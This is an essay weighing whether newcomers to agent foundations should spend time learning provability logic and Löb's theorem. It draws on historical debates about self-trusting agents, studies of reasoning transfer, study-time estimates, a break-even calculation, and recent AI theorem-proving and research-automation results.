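Few newcomers to agent foundations will need provability logic to prove their own theorems, but one can still argue for studying it as training.

1. A capable agent has to reason about itself, about its successors and about other agents that reason about it.
2. This kind of reasoning fails in ways that intuition misses.
3. Logicians know exactly when and why it fails in formal theories.
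4. So someone who studies these failures in logic will judge self-reference better elsewhere, including in systems that don't use proofs.

Most critics have doubted that real agents will encounter these failures. Far fewer people have asked whether studying the failures improves judgement, although that question matters more to a learner.

### Agents that don't reason by proof

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records what outside specialists and its own technical advisers thought of MIRI's work before a grant decision. One of the papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with the Löbian obstacle in HOL, a logic that researchers use to verify software by computer. Their program embeds a copy of HOL inside HOL. If the copy proves a statement by assuming that n sets of a certain enormous size exist,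 the outer system can conclude that it is true by assuming n + 1 of them. A self-updating program could therefore approve successors for any fixed number of generations, using one more assumption for each.

The outside reviewer called this "an important milestone toward formal analysis of systems with some level of self-understanding". The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

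The two internal advisers doubted that the obstacle was real. One thought it would probably disappear for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, and added that anyone who considered the question closed had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. The other expected AI systems to be "heuristic reasoners, which use logic when useful", and rated the work less promising than most AI safety research. This adviser thought that if theorem-proving agents did appear, one could simply give the first agent enough extra axioms for as many generations as necessary.

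Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded most of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", and agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. He rejected the remedy of extra axioms because MIRI wasn't worried about running out of generations. MIRI thought the obstacle arose from the lack of a theory of how to reason about oneself, and wanted to use it to work out what was missing.

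He argued that heuristics don't make the problem irrelevant, because a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. He added, "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems, after all." Someone who designs heuristics for self-reasoning should therefore know what distinguishes reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

Diagonalisation applies well beyond logic. Suppose a neural network predicts what any given program will do. We can write a program that runs the network on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the network predicts, so the network will be wrong about it, however it makes its predictions. But the proof of Löb's theorem also uses the three derivability conditions, and D2 fails if □ means "is at least 90 per cent probable". So a student of logic can expect self-reference to cause some trouble in almost any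 system, but can't assume the trouble will take the form Löb's theorem describes.

Approximating something unworkable isn't always a bad idea either. The probabilistic reflection principle approximates exact self-knowledge and so avoids its contradiction, but it runs into the procrastination paradox. Nobody could have predicted that from a general rule about approximations. This is good evidence for Soares's view that designers need to understand the difference between safe and unsafe self-reference, but not for his expectation that a flawed ideal will spoil the heuristics based on it.

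Much the same dispute had taken place online in 2013, the year Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released the draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, pointed out that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason to expect AI systems to be different. Christiano replied that this only shows a solution exists. Nobody had a formal framework for an agent that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs match reality", and moving to probability had weakened the impossibility proofs without showing how to build such an agent.

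A MIRI researcher, evidently Fallenstein, agreed with Steinhardt that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but thought it too unreliable for repeated self-modification. Suppose someone copied Steinhardt's mind into a computer, and the copy made billions of small changes to itself, checking each one by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values or to stop long before the billionth change for lack of confidence. The only known way to be confident enough about most of the changes was formal proof, which runs into the obstacle again. Steinhardt thought some other form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, would probably be safe enough. Neither could show the other was wrong, and the tiling theorems about probabilistic agents still rest on assumptions too strong to settle the question.

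In 2024 a reader of Demski's appeal for collaborators suggested that researchers could avoid the issue, because an AI system could become very capable without changing its basic learning procedure and would then never have to approve a full redesign of itself. The person who replied, evidently Demski, doubted that anyone could guarantee this for an algorithm they didn't understand, because it might produce inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. But Demski no longer wanted agents to prove that each action is safe, and preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole. So the researchers who know the subject best still expect advanced AI systems to reason about themselves, but hardly any expect them to do it by searching for proofs.

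### Mistakes that come naturally

The evidence that intuition fails here is much stronger. The mathematicians and computer scientists who got Critch's question about FairBotₖ wrong had years of mathematical training, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough.

The 2013 discussions contain several more examples. In one, Steinhardt suggested requiring every proposed modification to come with a proof of its safety. This would exclude modifications that are safe but not provably so, which didn't seem a serious loss. Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from this rule, which leads to the Löbian obstacle and therefore excludes far more than a few awkward cases.

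This doesn't refute Steinhardt's larger point that an AI system can choose successors that are easy to verify. One could, for instance, divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions, list every possible transition between them, and check the resulting diagram mechanically. Engineers verify complicated software this way. Fallenstein objected that the method requires detailed knowledge of how the successor works. Nobody could use it on the millionth successor, designed by a far more intelligent system on principles that much earlier systems wouldn't understand.

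Another reader accepted that PA can't prove that its own proofs are sound and concluded that a serious AI system would need a stronger theory. Switching to a stronger tool is sensible for most limitations, but it fails here because Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger theory.

People also make the opposite mistake of seeing impossibility where there is none. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Some people wrongly infer that software verification is hopeless. The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and engineers can choose to write the kinds of programs they know how to verify. Steinhardt and Fallenstein agreed about this, but each thought the other's argument came too close to ignoring it.

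### Other ways to learn about self-reference

Jonah Sinick, who also took part in the 2013 discussions, asked why anyone should single out mathematical logic instead of game theory or neural networks. He argued that people reason without it, and that the Chinese economy has kept improving itself while still pursuing growth, although nobody has proved that it will continue to. Someone replied that we can't know what we are getting if we build a reasoning system without understanding reasoning. Sinick answered that people can make a window shade without knowing how it blocks light.

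A flaw in the way a system evaluates its successors might have no visible effect for several generations, so an exact account of such flaws would be valuable. Logic provides one for theories like PA, and no other approach to self-trust is as precise. For example, it can show that PrudentBot needs PA+1 rather than PA for its second condition, or that Payor's program B will accept one successor and reject another that looks equally good.

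Soares defended logic more modestly, as the main tool available for claims such as "this program outputs 7", and wrote that MIRI was "happy to use better tools as they become available". Logical induction appeared that same month, so by his standard the case for learning about self-reference through provability logic has been weaker since.

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers recommended studying real learning systems instead, giving the example of Q-learning, a standard method for training agents by reward that tends to overestimate how well the agent will do. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. An agent that predicts its own success from its highest estimate will be too optimistic, even though each estimate is right on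 average. Double Q-learning fixes this by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another.

This mistake about oneself matters for self-trust. An agent might rely on its later self because that self will choose whatever it judges best. Provability logic doesn't help anyone notice the mistake, which comes from selecting among noisy estimates, because GL has no way to represent noise. A person who had learned about self-reference only from Löb's theorem would probably look for the flaw in the wrong place.

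### Evidence from students of logic and mathematics

Psychologists have investigated whether studying mathematics improves thinking in general, a question similar to whether studying logic improves judgement in other settings. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, trace the idea about mathematics back to Plato and describe the evidence as inconclusive. In an early study, Edward Thorndike compared pupils' scores on an intelligence test with the subjects they had taken for a year. French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, while arithmetic, geometry and algebra were associated with almost none.

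The most discouraging result concerns logic itself. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and three co-authors reported that 40 hours of training in the logic of "if" produced no significant improvement on four Wason selection problems, even though the training covered exactly the inferences these problems require. In one example, four cards show T, K, 7 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a T on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The answer is T and 4, because only a T paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule, but many people choose T and 7.

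Attridge and Inglis warn against reading too much into this. Cheng and co-authors set their problems in varying contexts, and later researchers have questioned whether the selection task measures reasoning about "if" at all. So they used a different test for their own study, with 32 abstract questions. Each gives a rule such as "if T then 7" and asks whether a conclusion follows. There are four types:

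- There is a T, so there is a 7.
- There is no T, so there is no 7.
- There is a 7, so there is a T.
- There is no 7, so there is no T.

The participants were 124 students aged about 16 from five English schools, 77 taking mathematics and 47 taking English literature without mathematics. The students took the test at the start and end of the school year. The final analysis covers the 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students who took it both times.

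The mathematics students' reasoning changed more, although their course didn't teach the logic of "if". Of 929 examination questions set for such courses over three years, only one contained an explicit "if…then" sentence. The mathematics students' scores on tests of general intelligence and of willingness to check an intuitive answer didn't rise more than the literature students' did, so neither seems to explain the difference. But the students had chosen their own subjects, and the mathematics group started with higher scores on both tests. Attridge and Inglis adjusted for those differences but couldn't rule out others they didn't measure.

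The mathematics students moved towards what psychologists call the defective reading of "if", on which "if p then q" is irrelevant when p is false. They didn't move towards the logician's reading, which PA uses and on which "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. The two readings give the same answers to the first three types of question, but the last conclusion follows immediately only on the logician's reading.

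The difference matters for agents that act on proofs. In the problem of the $5 and $10 bills, the agent goes wrong because "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true when the agent doesn't take the $10. A person who reads "if" in the defective way would dismiss that sentence as irrelevant and might never suspect that a program could act on it. Studying mathematics may therefore improve reasoning in general without revealing this trap. A logic course does explain the trap, but Cheng's result suggests that people may not recognise it in an unfamiliar form.

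Two other studies that Attridge and Inglis describe show how hard it is to separate training from selection. Lehman and Nisbett followed American undergraduates for four years and found that, among science students, those who took more mathematics courses improved more at reasoning with "if". Inglis and Simpson found that mathematics undergraduates arrived at university already better at it than equally intelligent students of other subjects, and didn't change during their first year. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* is more relevant here because it includes academics as well as several levels of student. But it compares different people instead of following the same ones, so it has the same difficulty and leaves open whether abstract mathematical work produces specific reasoning skills.

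None of these studies tested provability logic, most of the participants were much younger than a typical researcher, and the tasks were far from what the participants had studied. Checking whether a new agent design depends on □φ → φ is much closer to a textbook logic exercise than choosing cards is, so the negative results are only weak evidence against studying provability logic for that purpose. They are stronger evidence against the idea that learning Löb's theorem will improve someone's judgement about neural networks, where nothing in the problem looks like a formula about proofs.

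The evidence from agent foundations itself is only anecdotal. Christiano and Garrabrant both worked with Löb's theorem before producing important results that don't use it. Perhaps studying the logic trained them, or perhaps it attracted people who would have done well anyway, as with the mathematics undergraduates. A reader of one online introduction to the subject had studied a proof of Gödel's theorem at university and still suspected a trick in it. They could repeat the argument but couldn't say which part was essential or what would change if the assumptions did.

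Expertise doesn't guarantee good intuitions either. Critch had proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem before he, Dennis and Russell made their mistake about DIMCID and CooperateBot. They had the knowledge they needed, but the case looked too obvious to check. This suggests that the logic helps mainly as a method of calculation, which works only if a person suspects the case needs one.

Yudkowsky had a different benefit in mind. In an email that Soares reproduces, he wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity, and that much of its value comes from getting more people to see a problem before they walk into it. He didn't think this depended on complicated mathematics. He thought usable methods would probably have simple cores, each "the sort of core concept that takes up three paragraphs". An explanation that short could show that a self-trusting agent has a problem,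 but it couldn't cover most of the theory of GL.

### A chain of thesis advisers

Löb's theorem corrects the natural belief that if someone reasons exactly as I do and has accepted a claim, I can safely accept it too. A participant in a 2013 MIRI workshop illustrated the problem with a parable. A young mathematician believes a surprising theorem because her thesis adviser told her it was true, and she has carefully established that her adviser uses the same standards of proof as she does. The adviser heard it from an earlier adviser after making the same check, and the chain goes back forever, in a world that had no beginning. Everyone in the chain has verified the previous person's standards, but nobody has ever proved the theorem, and it may be false.

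Löb's theorem shows that the obvious response, demanding more careful checks, can't help. The mathematician's principle is □φ → φ applied to her own standards, so it would let her prove any claim, true or false, however honest and competent the people are. Someone who knows this will look instead for a quantity that decreases at each step back and eventually runs out, because without one the chain could go on for ever.

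In the descending series of theories, that quantity is the strength of the theory. At the workshop, Nik Weaver proposed a different quantity, which lets every agent keep using PA. An agent may act if PA proves that the action is safe, or if PA proves that PA proves it, and so on for any number of repetitions. Suppose a theorem-proving machine displays a lemma together with the number of repetitions, say 1,584. A second machine that relies on the first must display at least 1,585. Following the chain back from the second machine leads, within 1,585 steps, to a machine that proved the lemma itself. An agent that sees the lemma without a number knows only that some number exists, and can't use the lemma.

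The same question is useful outside formal proofs. If each reviewer in a series, human or AI, approves a piece of work because the previous reviewer was reliable, we can ask whether any of them looked at the work. Someone could think of this without studying logic, but Löb's theorem makes it harder to believe that good enough reviewers would solve the problem.

### Proofs that someone can check

The theorem misleads people who remember it as "a logical agent can't trust its own proofs". They may conclude that an AI system that uses PA can't accept a lemma from another program that uses PA. It can, if the program supplies the proof. For any particular number n, PA proves

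Prf(n, φ) → φ,

or "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it doesn't, PA can verify that by checking the proof line by line, and the implication holds because its first part is false. Löb's theorem applies only to the more general claim that if there is some n that codes a proof of φ, then φ. It therefore limits trust in proofs that the agent hasn't seen, and places no limit on trust in proofs that it can check.

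This distinction came up in a long online argument between Morgan Rogers and Demski. Rogers held that the Löbian obstacle isn't a real obstacle, because any agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on its logic being sound without having proved it, and can rely on another agent's proofs in the same way. Demski replied that writing this reliance into the agent as an axiom only moves the problem to a stronger theory. Demski also argued that an agent needs to hand over decisions, which accepting someone else's proofs doesn't achieve. Demski later admitted having been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

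Another reader then pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from delegating the search for proofs that it will check itself. The theorem becomes an obstacle only if the agent delegates open-ended decisions to a successor whose reasoning it won't see. Someone who overlooks this difference could dismiss a good way of using an untrusted AI system. Duclaux and colleagues used AI agents this way in their work on program games. The agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checked the proofs.

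## What does a newcomer give up by studying it?

Little in the careers of experienced researchers suggests that they treat provability logic as a sunk cost, choosing problems that use Löb's theorem because they already spent years on it. Christiano and Garrabrant moved on to other mathematics, and Demski's recent theorems about tiling contain no modal logic. Someone who already knows GL can work out a match between two modal agents in minutes, so it makes sense for them to use it even where it is only slightly better than the alternative.

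A newcomer hasn't yet put any time into provability logic, so the charge of sunk-cost reasoning doesn't apply to them. Their opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same hours. Other people's sunk costs can still influence them if they follow a reading list whose compilers included whatever they already knew. They can also fall into sunk-cost reasoning themselves, for example by finishing Boolos's textbook because they have already spent 100 hours on it, even though they realise they won't need the rest.

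### Estimating the hours

Published figures for study time are scarce, so any estimate is rough. A graduate course is a convenient unit. Barak (2025) scheduled *CS 2881R*, a Harvard course on AI safety, for two hours and 45 minutes a week. Over a 13-week term, that is about 36 hours of class, or a little over 100 hours in total if students work two hours outside class for each hour in it.

Basic knowledge of provability logic takes much less time. The proof of Löb's theorem has twelve lines, and a reader who takes the derivability conditions on trust could study it, derive Gödel's second theorem and work through the Löbian obstacle in perhaps 10 to 20 hours. Working knowledge also requires practice with models and fixed points, which might bring the total to 40 to 60 hours. Full knowledge requires the seven relevant chapters of Boolos, which come to about 120 pages if they are of average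 length. At one to two hours a page, including exercises, they would take 120 to 240 hours.

| Depth | Rough total | Another use of the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10–20 hours | A first pass over natural latents or finite factored sets |
| Working | 40–60 hours | Half a graduate course in probability or information theory |
| Full | 120–240 hours | One or two graduate courses in learning theory, or 15 to 30 full days of experiments |

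A newcomer who needs practice in writing proofs gives up less overall by studying provability logic, but a course in learning theory also provides that practice, and more of the programmes use its material.

Course designers seem to think a basic knowledge of logic is enough. Barak's prerequisites were mathematical maturity, proofs, probability, information theory and the basics of machine learning, but not logic. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course for 2026–27, draws on logic, probability and statistics, learning theory, geometry, optimisation and game theory. If a 100-hour course divided its time equally among those six, logic would get about 17 hours. Self-study can lead to similar choices. *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022), which drew on MIRI's old research guide and Wentworth's study plan, wrote up textbooks on set theory, linear algebra and probability.

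### Prerequisites that keep growing

These estimates assume the student will take some facts on trust. Learning every prerequisite first takes far longer. RAISE, a small project that spent about two years building an online course for future AI safety researchers, came close to asking students to do that.

RAISE began publishing in 2018, planning to release one module every Friday. In *Soon a weekly AI safety prerequisites module on LessWrong*, the organisers announced at least 20 weeks of material and said that completing it should prepare students to understand most work in AI safety. They wanted to "80/20 a bachelor's degree" by teaching 80 per cent of the relevant concepts with 20 per cent of the material.

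RAISE's main path eventually had 20 levels. It started with basic logic and set theory, then covered Turing machines, abacus machines (a second model of computation), recursive functions, the equivalence of these definitions of computability, and model theory. Gödel's incompleteness theorems came in level 20. LaVictoire's note reaches Löb's theorem much sooner because it assumes facts about coding and computability that RAISE built up from the beginning.

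Each level had a reasonable justification. The incompleteness theorems depend on expressing computable relations in arithmetic, which requires a definition of computability, which is easier to state with some set theory. But this reasoning can justify almost any addition and provides no stopping point. RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* reports that, nine months after the start, the team had added lessons for four months and then paused to rework the seven levels it had published. It still hoped to add machine learning, but never did. When someone asked how long the material would take, a member of RAISE didn't know, although early statistics suggested that it would at least be quicker than finding and understanding the right papers alone.

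RAISE closed in 2019 after two funders turned it down. It's hard to tell how much the syllabus was to blame, because the project had other problems. It never had more than two months' funding, and most of the 80 or more people who volunteered to write material didn't turn up consistently. But some critics did object to the content. One thought the team, which had little research experience, had taught the obvious subjects instead of the useful ones. Another thought the hard part of agent foundations was working out which questions to ask, and that the course didn't teach this.

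A third critic, a working researcher, distinguished mathematical knowledge, such as knowing what Pythagoras' theorem states, from mathematical thinking, such as being able to prove it from first principles. The researcher considered the thinking extremely useful for AI safety and the knowledge mostly not, even for research like MIRI's. If that is right, the benefit of studying GL comes mainly from doing the exercises, and a student could get the same benefit from another branch of mathematics.

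A more radical objection is that the most important ideas may need no advanced mathematics. One sceptic imagined a person in 10,000 BC who thinks of breeding docile sheep without knowing any genetics. Someone replied that trial and error can work, but leaves hidden flaws that mathematics could have exposed. The sceptic then accepted that one might need mathematics to prove an idea correct or to show that it holds only in special cases. Löb's theorem provided a similar check on the idea that an agent could trust any successor that uses the same proofs. Following that argument takes only basic knowledge, a small fraction of what RAISE set out to teach.

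Other people have argued for learning as much mathematics as possible, as fast as possible. One learner wanted to understand many areas deeply within a year or two, because alignment might require entirely new mathematics and dangerous AI might arrive that soon. The same learner thought that even five years was only "almost reasonable" for learning one or two subfields well enough to contribute, so the plan depends on finding much better ways to study.

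Wentworth and Garrabrant argue for breadth on the more practical grounds that the first exposure to a subject brings most of the benefit. At 20 hours each, a newcomer could get a first exposure to ten subjects in 200 hours. There is a good case for making provability logic one of the ten, but someone who spends all 200 hours on it gives up the other nine and benefits least from the last hours.

### A break-even calculation

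Suppose a newcomer hasn't yet chosen a research programme and is deciding whether to learn provability logic now or wait until a project requires it. The numbers in this example are invented, but the study times are close to the estimates above.

A newcomer needs 50 hours to gain a working knowledge of provability logic, and has a 10 per cent chance of joining a project that requires it. Learning it at that point would take 70 hours, because delays and false starts would add 20. A newcomer who waits would therefore spend 7 hours on average, so one who learns it now gives up an average of 43 hours.

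In general, let H be the hours of study, D the extra hours lost by learning late, and p the chance of needing the logic. Learning now costs H, and waiting costs p(H + D) on average. The two are equal when

p = H / (H + D).

| Depth | Hours now (H) | Extra hours if late (D) | Chance of need (p) | Average cost of waiting | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15 | 5 | 40% | 8 hours | 75% |
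| Working | 50 | 20 | 10% | 7 hours | 71% |
| Full | 200 | 60 | 2% | 5 hours | 77% |

The answer depends more on the chance of needing the logic than on the hours of study, because a newcomer who waits and then needs it has to spend those hours too. If working knowledge took 25 hours instead of 50, the break-even chance would still be 56 per cent. If it took 100 hours, the figure would be 83 per cent. With the chance fixed at 10 per cent, learning late would have to waste 450 extra hours before early study saved time on average. But a student who has already agreed to work on program games might put the chance at 95 per cent. It would then be better to start now, because waiting would take about 67 hours on average, compared with 50 for studying now.

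The calculation assumes that people recognise when they need the logic, which is least plausible for someone who has never encountered Löb's theorem. Such a person might spend weeks designing a self-trusting agent without suspecting that anything rules it out. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of wasting 100 hours this way. That adds 10 hours to the average time spent by someone who waits to acquire basic knowledge, raising it to 18 hours, more than the 15 it takes to learn. The argument is much weaker for the deeper levels, because a person with basic knowledge can usually tell that a design depends on □φ → φ and learn the rest then.

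### When AI systems write the proofs

Much of the time it takes to learn provability logic fully goes into learning to produce proofs, and machines can now do a lot of this work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results by an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by specialists in formal proof, calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers in Lean. A student can now find out whether a lemma about provability is correct without being able to prove it.

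They do have to know what the lemma means. The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to learn Lean, discussed the OpenAI release in November. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives four questions to ask about such code, the first being whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. One example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but the claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ.

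Nobody will ever prove that version, so the error would be found. A statement that is true but isn't the one people wanted is harder to catch. The OpenAI release contained 722 papers, and about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the conjecture.

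Checking a statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Just understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The specialists' main worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* is that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage".

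Provability logic offers a good example of a correct theorem that would mislead a careless reader. In the 1930s J. Barkley Rosser found a variant of the formula Prov. It counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has an equal or smaller code number. Since PA is consistent, Rosser's formula is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. Yet PA can prove that ⊥ isn't provable in Rosser's sense:

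1. PA has a proof of ¬⊥. Let m be its code number.
2. PA can check every number up to m and confirm that none of them codes a proof of ⊥.
3. If a number larger than m coded a proof of ⊥, Rosser's rule would exclude it, because m codes a proof of ¬⊥ and is smaller.

PA proves the consistency statement built from Rosser's provability formula. An AI system could prove this in Lean under the name "PA proves its own consistency", and the proof would be valid. It wouldn't contradict Gödel's second theorem, which concerns the ordinary provability formula. Someone who knows basic provability logic would know to check the derivability conditions, D1 to D3. The proof of Löb's theorem works for any formula that satisfies all three, so Rosser's formula must violate at least one. It satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3. In a paper about self-trusting agents, replacing the ordinary formula with Rosser's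 could make the Löbian obstacle seem to disappear.

AI therefore makes some kinds of knowledge less valuable and others more valuable. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets the architecture of a project while others fill in the holes. He meant human collaborators, but the Lean work on program games was organised in much the same way with AI agents. Payor's chocolate example also suggests that human judgement matters most in choosing definitions. Once Payor had replaced "good" with "good*", the proof was easy, and the remaining question was whether good* was a property worth having.

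Proofs can still help a student, because people often learn why a definition has a particular condition by trying to prove the theorem without it. But a student can do this for Löb's theorem in an afternoon, and working through the dozen pages needed to prove D3 seems unlikely to improve anyone's choice of definitions as much.

### What AI still does badly

Evidence from outside mathematics also suggests that AI systems find it harder to choose what to do than to do it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its human employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

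In one failure, GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of a pilot experiment. It had allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's next round of tests included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard.

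In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents the more ambitious task of finding a new machine learning technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the improvement in that paper, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

These tests covered data work and machine learning, where no tool like Lean can confirm success, so they may be weak evidence about theoretical research. Their results may also soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Even if judgement remains scarce, provability logic trains only a narrow kind of it, and knowing Löb's theorem would not have helped anyone notice that the models had run out of room to answer.

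AI also changes how much a newcomer could accomplish instead of studying. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the same speed-up held for other experimental work, 200 hours with Fable 5 would accomplish what took 360 with Opus 4.6, so a student who spent those 200 hours on Boolos would give up more than before.

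AI tutors may also speed up study. If they halved all the hours in the break-even example, the break-even chance would stay at 71 per cent and a wrong decision would waste half as much time. If they mainly made the logic easier to pick up mid-project, the case for learning it in advance would weaken. Reducing D from 20 hours to 10 would raise the break-even chance for working knowledge to 83 per cent.

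### Slow study under different forecasts

A student with ten hours a week would need about 20 weeks to learn provability logic fully. How much that matters depends partly on when AI systems take over most theoretical research. If that happens in a year, the student will have spent nearly 40 per cent of the remaining time preparing. In early 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed at every task he gave it, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. On roughly that schedule, 20 weeks is about a tenth of the time left. If automation takes 15 years, it is less than 3 per cent.

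How much time a forecast leaves doesn't by itself determine whether the logic is worth studying. With 15 years available, a student has time for the 20 weeks of study but can also wait to see which programme they join, so the decision still depends on how likely they are to need the logic. With one year available, there is no time for knowledge that becomes useful only later, but the basics take just a week or two to learn and can be useful immediately. If AI systems start producing proofs about whether their successors are trustworthy, somebody will have to judge whether the theorems establish what people need. That skill would lose its value only when AI systems could also do this reliably and people had good reason to believe them.

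### Paid places for theorists

Funding for this kind of theory is easier to find than it was in 2024, when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Resolution now employs Demski and Garrabrant, the Alignment Project funded the new work on program games, and Dovetail, MATS and Kosoy offered places to newcomers in 2026.

None of the three calls for newcomers listed provability logic as a qualification, so knowing GL would do little by itself to help someone get a place. A small original result could help more. For example, calculating a search limit at which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate would be evidence of the experience Kosoy requires in proving original theorems.
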